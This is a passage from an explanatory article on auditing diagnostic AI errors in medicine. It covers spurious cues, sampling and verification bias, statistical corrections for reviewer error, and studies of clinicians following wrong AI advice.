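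To find out whether these features mattered, the researchers trained a classifier on 1,152 films in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. The training labels therefore gave it no reason to prefer the disease to the drain. They measured accuracy in each of the four combinations of disease and drain, and reported the worst:

| Training | Accuracy in the worst group |
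|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the 1,152 films | 33.3% |
| Training on films balanced for drains | 56.0% |
| Training with a penalty for relying on the cues found by the language model | Matched or exceeded 56.0% in several versions |

The improvement suggests that the language model had found features that carried the drain cue. But each group contained only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's result by four percentage points, and 56% is barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

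The experiment had little expert checking. Its main account describes no clinician reviewing the scores, and the drain labels used to test the result came from a detector. A feature that the language model described as a drain might also respond to the edge of a collapsed lung, which is also a thin line across the chest. Suppressing that feature would then remove some evidence for the disease along with the cue. A radiologist could check for this by viewing the films that most strongly activate each of the 38 features, which would take far less time than labelling thousands of films.

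### Cues that nobody has named

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that a list of cues prepared in advance is not enough, because it contains only what its writer thought of and new devices or treatments can make it out of date. Reading through the errors, as their radiologist did, avoids that problem but depends on somebody spotting the pattern. If a dangerous kind of error occurs only a few times a year, there may never be a visible pattern to spot.

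They also tried to find groups automatically. They took the network's internal description of each pneumothorax film, grouped similar films with a standard clustering method, and looked for groups with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of films in the group with more errors and 84% of films in the group with fewer. A radiologist comparing the two groups would have noticed the drains quickly. The same method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other, even though the model did markedly better on films with implants.

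Searches for high-error groups can mislead. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A search might return only the 10% it got wrong, and someone looking at that group would conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. Once reviewers have a name for the suspected cue, they need to collect all the images that show it, including those the model got right, and recalculate the error rate.

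### Testing a product from the outside

Hospitals usually can't inspect the network inside the software they buy, so they can't use gradient maps, sparse autoencoders, or counterfactual generators trained the way DeGrave and colleagues trained theirs. DeGrave and colleagues had to exclude other high-profile classifiers because the developers declined to release the full models. Some products display their own heat map, but reviewers can't interpret it unless the maker explains how the product calculates it.

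A hospital can run removal tests and subgroup comparisons with only images and the product's outputs. If the product returns a yes or no without a score, the hospital can't measure the size of an effect, but it can still see whether the answer changes. A dermatology clinic could repeat the ink test with a pen and 30 moles it knows to be harmless. If its product behaved like the one tested in 2018, it would classify about 5 of them as melanoma before they were marked and about 16 after.

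## How the choice of cases for review changes the result

Suppose a hospital has confirmed 400 errors by its diagnostic classifier. In 360 of them the score was close to the threshold, so the model had low confidence. In the other 40 it had high confidence. Reviewers examine 40 errors of each kind and call 4 of the low-confidence errors and 24 of the high-confidence errors unjustified. They have therefore labeled 28 of the 80 reviewed errors, or 35%, as unjustified.

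This figure doesn't describe the hospital's errors, because high-confidence errors make up half of the review sample but only a tenth of the 400. If 10% of the low-confidence errors are unjustified, the 360 should include about 36 of them. Adding the 24 high-confidence ones gives 60 of 400, or 15%. The same reviewers, applying the same standard, could have produced several other figures:

| Errors sent to the reviewers | Share they would be expected to call unjustified |
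|---|---|
| 40 high-confidence errors | 60% |
| 40 of each kind | 35% |
| A random sample of the 400 | 15% |
| 40 low-confidence errors | 10% |

A maker could advertise the 10% and a critic could publish the 60%, and neither would have misreported a label.

### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

The general rule is to count each reviewed case as one over its chance of selection. If case i had a chance πᵢ of entering the review sample, and yᵢ is 1 when reviewers call it unjustified and 0 otherwise, then

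share = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

Each low-confidence error had a 40/360, or one in nine, chance of being reviewed, so each one reviewed counts as nine errors. The reviewers examined every high-confidence error, so each counts as one. The formula gives (4 × 9 + 24 × 1)/(40 × 9 + 40 × 1) = 60/400, the same 15%. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, checked algorithms that search patients' electronic records for a disease. Reviewers read the charts of all the patients the algorithm flagged and a random sample of the others. In simulations, analysing the reviewed charts without weights overstated sensitivity (the share of true cases found) by 0.129 on average and understated specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) by 0.381.

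Even after weighting removes the bias, an estimate can still be very uncertain. Tang and colleagues also tested their design on an algorithm for detecting the return of breast cancer, using 2,503 patients whose charts they had read in full. The algorithm's true sensitivity was 63.0%. Estimates from repeated samples of 125 unflagged patients averaged 65.5%, but individual estimates commonly ranged from 45% to 87%. A typical sample contained about two missed recurrences, each representing about 19 patients, so one more or one fewer changed the estimate substantially.

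The hospital's 15% has the same weakness on a smaller scale. By the method Tang and colleagues use, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 25%. All of that uncertainty comes from the low-confidence errors, since the reviewers examined every high-confidence one. A simple random sample of 80 errors would have estimated the overall share slightly more precisely, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points instead of 4.1. But it would have included only about eight high-confidence errors, too few to learn much about them. The even split makes sense for a hospital that cares most about high-confidence errors, as long as it weights the result.

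Weighting works only if every case had a known chance of selection above zero. Several common ways of choosing cases don't meet that condition.

### All known errors

Even a review of every known error covers a selected sample, because a hospital knows about an error only if somebody has established the correct diagnosis. Doctors tend to follow up positive results with a biopsy or another scan, and to send patients with negative results home. Accuracy figures based only on the patients who were followed up are therefore subject to verification bias.

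Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, illustrate it with a heart scan for narrowed coronary arteries. The test is not an AI system, but the arithmetic is the same. Of 2,688 patients who had the scan, only 471 went on to have angiography, an invasive test that served as the reference standard:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
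| **Positive scan** | 195 | 232 |
| **Negative scan** | 5 | 39 |

Taken at face value, the scan has a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. It appears to detect disease very well but to identify healthy people very poorly, largely because so few people with a negative scan had the second test.

A panel reviewing all the known errors would receive 232 false positives and 5 misses, so the share it called unjustified would depend almost entirely on the false positives. Yet 5 of the 44 verified patients with a negative scan had the disease. If the same proportion held among the unverified negatives, every 1,000 of them would include about 114 missed cases. That projection assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors chose whom to verify for reasons unrelated to the disease. If they sent patients with a negative scan for angiography because something else worried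 them, 114 is too high. Arifin and Yusof describe corrections for both situations, but when the choice depended on the disease itself, the correction needs information that the verified cases don't contain.

The same gap appears in evaluations of imaging AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven had checked women with a negative screening result against a cancer registry. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* reports that in thyroid ultrasound, laboratories generally examined tissue only from nodules that surgeons removed, so the evaluations left out nodules that doctors only monitored, most of which were presumably benign.

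Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, review how much this matters for software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. In a survey in Lesotho, the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72% depending on how the analysts treated people without a confirmed result. In a project in the Philippines, raising the software's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 appeared to increase the share of missed cases from 4.4% to 10.0%. Both percentages are rough because the project rarely tested people the software cleared.

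Incomplete testing can also make the software's correct results look like errors. In a study of people living with tuberculosis patients, a single routine sputum test found only 7 of the 23 cases present at the start. Among people with a high software score and a negative first test, more than 30% were found to have tuberculosis through further tests or follow-up. A hospital that relied on the first test would have sent everyone in this group to its reviewers as false positives, including those later found to have tuberculosis.

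Even in a careful study, a few unverified patients can change the result. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports that software missed none of 25 patients whose diabetic eye disease needed a referral. But 15 patients with a negative software result had no complete reference standard. Sensitivity would fall from 100% to 89.3% if three of them had disease that needed a referral, and to 62.5% if all 15 did. That worst case is unlikely, but the verified results can't rule it out.

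### Discordant cases

Experts have fewer cases to review if they see only the discordant ones, in which the model and the clinician's report disagree. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) used this design in two Dutch centres, a general hospital and a cancer centre. Commercial software examined 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported. A second program extracted the findings from the written reports, and the system flagged any X-ray on which the software had found something that was not in the report.

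| Stage | Films |
|---|---|
| Analysed | 25,104 |
| Flagged as discordant | 5,289 (21.1%) |
| Judged by an external radiologist to contain a relevant missed finding | 47 |
| Confirmed by the centre's own radiologist | 35 |

The external radiologist, an employee of the software's maker, looked at all 5,289 discordant films in under five hours, about three seconds each. The 35 confirmed findings were 25 nodules, 6 small pneumothoraces and 4 areas of consolidation. The centres' radiologists rejected the other 12, usually because the finding was not clearly there.

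The design caught radiologists' mistakes with little effort, as intended, but it is much less suitable for studying the software's mistakes. The external radiologist put the other 5,242 films into one category, which mixed false alarms with real findings that didn't matter. Some flags arose from the wording of the report. In a random tenth of the flagged reports, 17.8% used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the second program could not match to a specific finding. Nobody can work out the software's error rate from that category. The radiologist could dismiss a mark in three seconds, but that is hardly enough time to decide whether a competent colleague might have made it.

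The system also did not flag films in which a radiologist reported a nodule that the software missed. A hospital that wanted to review its software's misses would have to collect those films as well.

The proportion of flags that matter depends heavily on the flagging rule. Topff and colleagues cite a study of emergency CT scans in which a tool flagged only 50 of 19,246 scans for unreported lung nodules above 6 mm, and 34 of the 50 led to a correction of the report. That is 68%, compared with under 1% in the Dutch centres. They also cite two studies limited to X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, which found relevant missed findings on 2.4% and 11.3% of X-rays. In their own study, the figure was 0.1% of all X-rays. They attribute the gap mostly to their including every type of report and using a stricter definition of relevance.

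Even a system that flagged disagreements in both directions would exclude the errors that the model and the clinician share. The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, warned about this in its 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests. Its worked example has 220 people, a new test and an older, imperfect one:

| New test and older test | People | Errors by the new test |
|---|---|---|
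| Disagree | 9 | 1 |
| Agree | 211 | 7 |

Someone who checked only the nine disagreements would find one of the new test's eight errors. They would also find the older test wrong in the other eight disagreements, and might conclude that the new test was nearly perfect. The FDA holds that checking disagreements against a reference standard can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. It also holds that valid error rates require checking at least some of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* shows how to analyse a study in which researchers check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Weighting suits this design well because every case has a known chance of selection.

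Reviewing only discordant cases raises the unjustified share of errors, because it leaves out errors that clinicians also make, which are more likely to be excusable. Suppose the hospital's labels of 60 unjustified and 340 justified errors are correct, and the reporting clinician independently made the same mistake in half of the justified cases and 5% of the unjustified ones. The discordant cases would then contain 170 justified and 57 unjustified errors, and the unjustified share would be 25% instead of 15%.

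That calculation assumes that clinicians wrote their reports without seeing the model's output. In a deployed system they have often seen it, and some will have followed it, as clinicians did with the biased models in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. When a clinician accepts an unjustified error, the case counts as an agreement and is left out of the review, although it may be the error that most needs attention.

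Cases chosen for disagreement can differ greatly from the full set, as a study of medical chatbots suggests. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had annotators mark factual errors in sections of chatbot answers, then sent 834 sections to adjudicators. Of these, 95% were chosen because annotators disagreed with each other or with a language model. Two annotators who judged the same section both marked an error 2% of the time, while two medical experts who judged the same section from the adjudicated pool both did so 79% of the time. Selection explains only part of this gap, because the annotators also missed many errors that the adjudicators confirmed, but it still makes 79% a very poor guide to how often the chatbots were wrong.

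### Cases that clinicians report

Many hospitals learn about software errors when a clinician complains. People are more likely to report a mistake that is absurd, memorable or harmful than one they might have made themselves. Suppose clinicians reported 30% of the unjustified errors and 5% of the justified ones. Reviewers would then receive 18 unjustified and 17 justified errors, so 51% of the errors they saw would be unjustified. If clinicians reported 10% of the justified errors instead, that share would be 35%.

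Weighting can't correct this bias, because nobody knows the reporting rates. A radiologist can notice a false positive because it is marked on the screen, but if the AI and the radiologist both miss a finding, nobody knows to report it. A hospital can use reports to discover unexpected kinds of error, but it shouldn't calculate a percentage from them.

Researchers can also choose difficult cases on purpose. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) built a test set for chest X-ray software at a Canadian hospital system. They combined the 250 most recent films with 160 selected for being difficult, dangerous to miss or otherwise awkward. They estimated that radiologists could collect over 80% of the set in six months by flagging suitable films during ordinary work. The commercial product they tested found 75.2% of the abnormal films among the recent 250. Its sensitivity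 was between 50% and 52.5% on films selected for critical, unusual or solitary findings.

Only the 75.2% figure estimates how the product would perform on the hospital's ordinary films. The selected films exposed weaknesses that a random sample of the same size would probably have missed, because some of the findings on them appear only a few times a year.

### The most confident errors and the errors that models share

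A hospital with time for only 40 reviews might pick the 40 most confident errors, because a confident mistake on a clear image is alarming. In the example, that choice would exclude all 36 low-confidence errors that the reviewers labeled unjustified. The reviewers labeled 24 of the 40 confident errors (60%) unjustified, but the low-confidence errors contain more unjustified cases in total because there are nine times as many of them.

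Some confident errors will also turn out to be mistakes in the labels, as with the skin slide on which all six dermatopathologists agreed with the model's diagnosis. Someone should therefore check the labels first.

Reviewing only the cases ranked as riskiest helps find failures but overstates how often a model fails. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, tested this with everyday photographs. They ranked the images that a model classified correctly by how well it handled digitally degraded copies, then measured its failures when a camera rephotographed the images from a screen or a print. The riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture, so testing only those images would give a failure rate 3.35 times the overall rate for screens and 2.25 times for prints.

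Reviewers can also examine errors that several models share, as Cino and colleagues did with skin lesions. Such a sample contains many hard or mislabelled images but excludes errors caused by flaws peculiar to one product, such as reliance on a cue specific to the hospitals that supplied its training images. It will therefore usually make a deployed classifier's errors look more excusable than they are.

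Shared errors aren't always excusable. In the Canadian test, the commercial product and three models trained on public datasets all missed what Sanayei and colleagues call an obvious case of pneumomediastinum, which is air in the space around the heart and can signal a surgical emergency. Models trained on similar lists of findings may have the same gaps, and in that case a shared miss isn't evidence that the film is difficult to read.

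### Correct answers reached through a spurious cue

All the designs so far, apart from the Canadian test set, are meant to find errors, so they would miss a classifier that detects a pneumothorax from the chest drain, because its answer is correct. There could be many such cases. If the 400 errors came from 10,000 films, the model was right on the other 9,600. If only 2% of those correct answers depended on a spurious cue, that would be 192 cases, more than three times the estimated number of unjustified errors.

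A hospital can estimate this figure by drawing a random sample of correct answers and applying the removal test or the subgroup comparison to it. Having a panel look at the images would achieve little, because a correct answer gives reviewers no reason to suspect a problem. Sanayei and colleagues included 40 pneumothorax films for this purpose, 20 with chest tubes and 20 without. That is enough to reveal a severe dependence on tubes but not a moderate one. If the model found the pneumothorax in 18 of the 20 films with tubes and 14 of the 20 without, chance alone could easily produce that gap of 20 percentage points.

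### Random samples of a deployed system

A random sample of all cases gives every kind of case a chance of selection without over-representing any, so it can include shared errors and correct answers with a bad basis. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest audits of this type. The audit covered ARDA, Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), which had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter, the auditors drew roughly 400 photographs at random from all uses of the algorithm. The published results cover 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

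For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. The graders found 146 such patients. The software classified four as only moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so it referred all 146.

The audit also shows how few errors of the rarer kind a random sample contains. The published figures imply about 127 false positives for severe disease, but after four and a half years of sampling, a panel judging whether the software's failures to recognise severe disease were excusable would have had only the four understaged cases to review.

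Brant and colleagues included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus. This is a reasonable way to establish the truth, but it is likely to remove the ambiguous photographs, where a wrong answer is easiest to excuse. A panel that labelled the errors in this sample would therefore probably overestimate the share of errors that are unjustified. The accuracy figures also exclude the 13.1% of photographs that the graders judged too poor to grade.

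A hospital could reduce the work by verifying every positive result and a random sample of the negatives, as Tang and colleagues did with patient records, and then weighting the sample to represent all the negatives. Most of its effort would go to the cases where errors are common, and it would still have an unbiased estimate of the misses. It could also review clinicians' reports and hand-picked difficult cases to look for new kinds of failure, as long as it excluded them when calculating the percentage.

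### Correcting for reviewers' own mistakes

Even with a perfect sample, the reviewers will mislabel some errors. Suppose they catch 70% of unjustified errors and wrongly condemn 10% of justified ones. If the true share of unjustified errors is t, the share they call unjustified will be

observed = 0.70t + 0.10(1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (observed − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10)

An observed 15% therefore implies a true share of 0.05/0.60, or about 8%, which is about 33 unjustified errors in the batch of 400. The reviewers would catch 23 of these and wrongly label 37 of the 367 justified errors as unjustified. That adds up to the 60 unjustified errors they appeared to find, more than half of which would actually be justified.

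This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which subtracts the rate of wrong condemnations from the observed share and divides the result by the rate of correct condemnations minus the rate of wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how the estimator behaves when language models grade other models' answers, and the problems also apply to human panels.

Applying the correction separately to the two kinds of error changes the estimate of where the unjustified ones are. Among the high-confidence errors, the unjustified share rises from 60% to (0.60 − 0.10)/0.60 = 83%, or about 33 of the 40. Among the low-confidence errors, it falls from 10% to zero, because four condemnations in 40 is the number expected from these reviewers if all the errors were justified. The 36 unjustified errors estimated among the 360 may therefore not exist.

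The correction can give impossible answers, such as a true share of −3% from an observed share of 8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points, set negative results to zero. That is sensible for reporting, but a negative result also suggests that the sample was unlucky or the assumed 10% was too high.

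The correction also magnifies uncertainty. Dividing by 0.60 widens the confidence interval, so the observed range of 9% to 25% becomes zero to about 25%, even if the 70% and 10% are exactly right. If reviewers caught 40% of unjustified errors and wrongly condemned 30% of justified ones, the divisor would be 0.10, and each percentage point in the observed share would change the estimate by ten points. The poor agreement among radiologists who graded colleagues' errors suggests that some panels could be that weak, in which case improving the panel would help more than correcting its results.

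Rare problems are especially hard to count. If only 1% of errors were unjustified, these reviewers would still label about 10.6% unjustified, and nearly all of those labels would be wrong. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for a condition found in about one in a thousand, warns that at such a low prevalence the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is close to perfect.

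Error rates measured in one setting can also mislead when applied to another. In one of Fiedler's tests, one language model graded biology answers from two others. The gap between its rate of accepting correct answers and its rate of accepting wrong ones was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can make the worse model look better. Similarly, a hospital that has measured a panel's error rates on skin photographs, or on one maker's product, may find quite different rates on other kinds of images or other products.

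The rates may also vary within a single review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, points out that the correction fails if labellers' error rates differ between items with more weight and items with less. Suppose the reviewers wrongly label 5% of justified low-confidence errors and 15% of justified high-confidence ones as unjustified, and still catch 70% of the unjustified errors in both groups. A trial with equal numbers of each would still show an average of 10%. But correcting each group with its own rate gives about 28 unjustified low-confidence errors and 33 high-confidence ones, for a total share of 15% instead of 8%. The low-confidence group is so large that lowering its rate from 10% to 5% nearly doubles the estimated share.

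The rates are hard to measure because there is no reference standard for whether an error is justified. Researchers could plant cases in which the cause of the error is established. Moles that a classifier calls melanoma only when they have ink around them could represent unjustified errors, and images that nearly every clinician misreads in a blind reading justified ones. These cases are clearer than most real ones, so reviewers would probably do better on them than in ordinary work.

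### When reviewers find nothing

If reviewers examine 60 randomly chosen errors and call none unjustified, the true share of unjustified errors could still be about 5%. If the true share is q, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 4.9%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, here 3/60 = 5%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 cases with none judged unjustified.

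The limit is slightly lower for a fixed batch, because the 60 reviewed errors are no longer in doubt. For a batch of 400, it is about 18 unjustified errors, or 4.5%. It is higher if reviewers overlook some. With a panel that catches 70% of unjustified errors, the limit rises from 4.9% to about 7%. (A panel that also condemned 10% of justified errors by mistake would get through 60 cases without condemning any only about twice in a thousand reviews. An empty result is therefore evidence that the panel is lenient, as well as evidence about the model.)

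The same arithmetic applies to the Indian audit. The system referred all 146 patients with severe disease, which is an excellent result but is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that it has referred at least 22,200 such patients since 2019. At a 2% miss rate, it would also have missed about 450. In the Dutch study, nobody reviewed the 19,815 films on which the software had nothing to add to the report. If a radiologist had checked 300 of them at random and found no missed disease, about 200 of the unreviewed films could still have shown missed disease.

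### Several errors from one patient or scanner

These formulas assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. If one patient has five X-rays in a week and the software marks the same old scar on all of them, a reviewer who has labelled one of the errors can predict the labels of the other four, so the five errors carry little more information than one.

A standard adjustment divides the number of cases by the design effect,

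1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the labels within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 60 errors came from 12 patients with five errors each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 errors are worth about 20 independent ones. Finding nothing unjustified among them would leave a share of up to 14% possible, not 5%.

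Large clusters matter even when the errors within them are only weakly similar. If the 60 errors came from three scanners, 20 from each, a ρ of only 0.1 would give a design effect of 2.9, almost the same loss. Scanners could plausibly produce this much similarity, for instance if one of them prints text in a corner of the film and the model responds to that text.

The FDA's formulas assume one sample per patient, and its guidance advises anyone with more than one per patient to consult FDA statisticians. Topff and colleagues had 25,104 films from 21,039 patients, so some patients contributed more than one. The Indian audit used one photograph per patient, which met the condition, but its patients came in groups of about 100 per site. A within-site correlation (ρ) of 0.01 would be enough to halve the effective sample size.

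Reviewers can avoid the problem by drawing one error per patient at random and weighting patients who had several. If they want to keep every error, they can calculate the confidence interval with a cluster bootstrap, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did for comments on 82 papers. In a hospital, this means repeatedly drawing whole patients with replacement and recalculating the share each time, so that the spread of the results reflects the number of patients as well as the number of errors. Three scanners are too few clusters for this to work well, and the hospital would learn more by reviewing errors from a fourth scanner than more errors from the same three.

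## Whether the distinction should change trust in a deployed system

Suppose two products are each wrong on 5% of cases, but reviewers label 15% of the first product's errors unjustified and 60% of the second's. Some writers would trust the second product less, because its errors are harder to predict and may become more common in a new hospital. Others would worry more about the first, because clinicians are less likely to catch a mistake that looks reasonable. Experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong advice support parts of both positions.

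### Spurious cues in a new hospital

A model's measured accuracy depends on the patients and equipment used in the test. If the model relies on a spurious cue, its accuracy also depends on how often the cue accompanies the disease. The model described earlier misses 10% of pneumothoraces on films with a chest drain and 30% on films without one. In a hospital where 80% of the pneumothorax films show a drain, it misses 14% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30). In an emergency department where none do, it misses 30%. The ink experiment showed that false positives can rise in the same way.

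Justified errors also vary between hospitals. A ward that takes many portable films of patients in bed should expect more of them, because those films are harder to read. But staff can see when a film is blurred and know from experience that blurred films are easy to misread. Nobody would guess from a film that the model was less reliable because the patient had no drain.

Errors from a spurious cue are also concentrated in particular groups, such as untreated patients with the drain model. Excusable errors can be concentrated too, as the hip fracture detector's were in patients with deformed hips. A hospital has to compare error rates across groups to find out which patients are most affected, however experts label the errors.

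### Strange error and the human standard

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that clinicians need to know more than an AI system's accuracy. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified to the extent that the process behind it is reliable. In their example, an oncologist considers a patient eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system gives the opposite answer. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases and the AI in 990. From these figures alone, a reliabilist would conclude that the AI's answer is better justified.

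Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject this conclusion using a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger sorts photographs and is nearly always right about which ones show cubes, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a blunder should shake confidence in Roger's other answers, even though his score is excellent. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that the nature and size of errors matter as well as their number.

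People can usually ignore this distinction when they judge human experts, because they make the same kinds of mistakes themselves and know roughly what to expect. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that reading a model's score in the same way assumes its judgements work like human ones, which they call an unjustified form of anthropocentrism. They consider a general distrust of AI just as anthropocentric, and want careful analysis of the errors instead.

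They also explain why strange errors are hard to anticipate. People see an elephant as closer to a hippopotamus than to a cube, but a model may rank the possible answers quite differently, so its second choice can be one that no person would consider. By definition, people also overlook whatever triggers a strange error. They therefore argue that developers can't always be blamed for the harm, and that compensation should not depend on finding someone to blame. They still hold developers responsible for ordinary errors that a thorough analysis would have found.

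Labels of justified and unjustified errors supply some of the information that Rathkopf and Heinrichs find missing from a score. But "justified" is a human standard. Even when a radiologist says "I might have made that mistake", the model may have made it for different reasons. Rathkopf and Heinrichs's objection to a reassuring score therefore applies to a reassuring label too.

A harder problem for their argument is that the AI in the chemotherapy example makes 10 errors where the oncologist makes 50. Patients would still do better with the AI unless its errors were, on average, more than five times as harmful. Rathkopf and Heinrichs face this trade-off in discussing a rule, based on a suggestion by Humphreys, that would allow only models whose answers always stay within a set distance of the truth. No finite test could prove that a model met the rule, and enforcing it would probably mean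 replacing some accurate but strange models with less accurate ones. They find that hard to justify where accuracy matters more to patients.

Clinicians can also get better at anticipating errors. Once a hospital discovers that its software misses pneumothoraces in patients without drains, clinicians can allow for it. The case for lower trust is therefore strongest when the software relies on cues that nobody has identified yet.

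### Errors that look right

Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, are more worried about errors that look reasonable. They work at the FDA and define a hallucination as a plausible error, whether or not it does harm. They compare two faulty CT images. One has streaks that a radiologist would recognise immediately and could trace to the scanner's limited tilt. The other, produced by software that sharpens low-resolution scans, shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient doesn't have. These additions are evident only when compared with a full-quality scan of the same patient.

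The usual safeguards, including a radiologist's intuition, work against the streaks but not against the extra bowel. Granstedt and colleagues infer from this that an AI device could lead to worse outcomes than a conventional one even if it made fewer harmful errors. This is an argument rather than a finding, and they concede that the threshold for "plausible" probably varies with the task and the observer.

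Their examples come from software that produces images or text, so they fit diagnostic classifiers only loosely. An error can also be plausible without being justified, like the invented bowel, which nothing in the patient justifies. An error's appearance affects whether a clinician will catch it, and its cause affects where it will happen again.

### Which false positives second readers correct

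*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) measured which errors radiologists catch. Either a commercial AI product or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read all 220 women's mammograms with the boxes visible, and could accept, dismiss or add to them.

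| Harmless finding marked by the AI | Second readers corrected it |
|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) | 29 of 46 (63%) |
| Microcalcifications (fine specks of calcium) | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Masses | 9 of 42 (21%) |

Radiologists know that coarse deposits are nearly always harmless, whereas a benign mass can look much like cancer. So the second readers corrected a smaller share of errors when the finding looked more like cancer, as Granstedt and colleagues would expect. At these rates, 100 errors on coarse deposits would leave 37 uncorrected, while 50 errors on masses would leave 39.

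Nobody rated how plausible each error was, so the type of lesion is only a proxy for plausibility. The second readers also always had a first opinion when they read these mammograms, and they might have recalled the women with benign masses without it. The 21% shows that a second reading often fails to remove such errors, but it doesn't show that the AI persuaded anyone.

The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first. Second readers corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI, and 13.6% when they didn't. But in 13 readings, their scepticism led them to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, usually a small mass or a subtle asymmetry.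 No second reader dismissed a cancer that a human first reader had marked.

### Which misses clinicians follow

A miss leaves no mark on the screen, so an absurd one looks the same as an understandable one.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists diagnose 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without a model's help, at least two weeks apart. The published figures imply that the model missed 6 of 39 invasive cancers. All six slides were hard to read, four because of slanting cuts, one because of crushed tissue, and one because the tumour lay under normal-looking tissue. These look like justified errors, and the model gave each of them a low confidence score.

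The pathologists found the cancer in 29 of 48 readings of these slides despite seeing the model's wrong answer, and missed it in 19. The same pathologist had made the right diagnosis unaided in only five of those 19, so the model can't have caused most of the misses. In the worst misses, the less experienced pathologists accepted the model's answers, such as normal tissue, despite the low confidence score. The model also mistook a precancerous change for cancer on three slides, and the pathologists corrected it every time.

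Overall, the model's help reduced missed cancers from about 54 to 35 of 312 readings. In 15 of those 35, the model had correctly identified a cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist overruled it and chose a precancerous change. Some pathologists might have missed those cancers without the model too, but clearly both rejecting its correct answers and following its errors were dangers.

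In that study, the model's misses were hard to avoid. An older experiment tested misses that radiologists rarely make. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, once without AI and three times with invented results that the radiologists believed came from real products. Twelve of the results were deliberately wrong. Without AI, the five radiologists in the analysis had a miss rate of only 2.7% on the four cancers that the invented results marked as normal. By the standard of blind re-reading, the supposed AI's misses were inexcusable, yet the radiologists followed many of them.

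Taib, Partridge and colleagues used a real product in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results as published in July 2026. In the table, the figures for mammograms are 100% minus the median sensitivity or specificity.

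| Wrong AI result | Readers wrong without AI | Readers wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer called normal, chest X-ray (4 cases) | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% |
| Healthy patient called abnormal, chest X-ray (8 cases) | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |
| Cancer missed, mammogram (14 cases) | 29% | 61% |
| Healthy breast marked, mammogram (14 cases) | 79% | 61% |

Both studies are small, but both found that an AI that misses a cancer can mislead experienced readers, even if most of them would have found the cancer alone. Taib and colleagues also found that readers' eyes settled slightly less often, and for slightly less time, on cancers the AI had missed.

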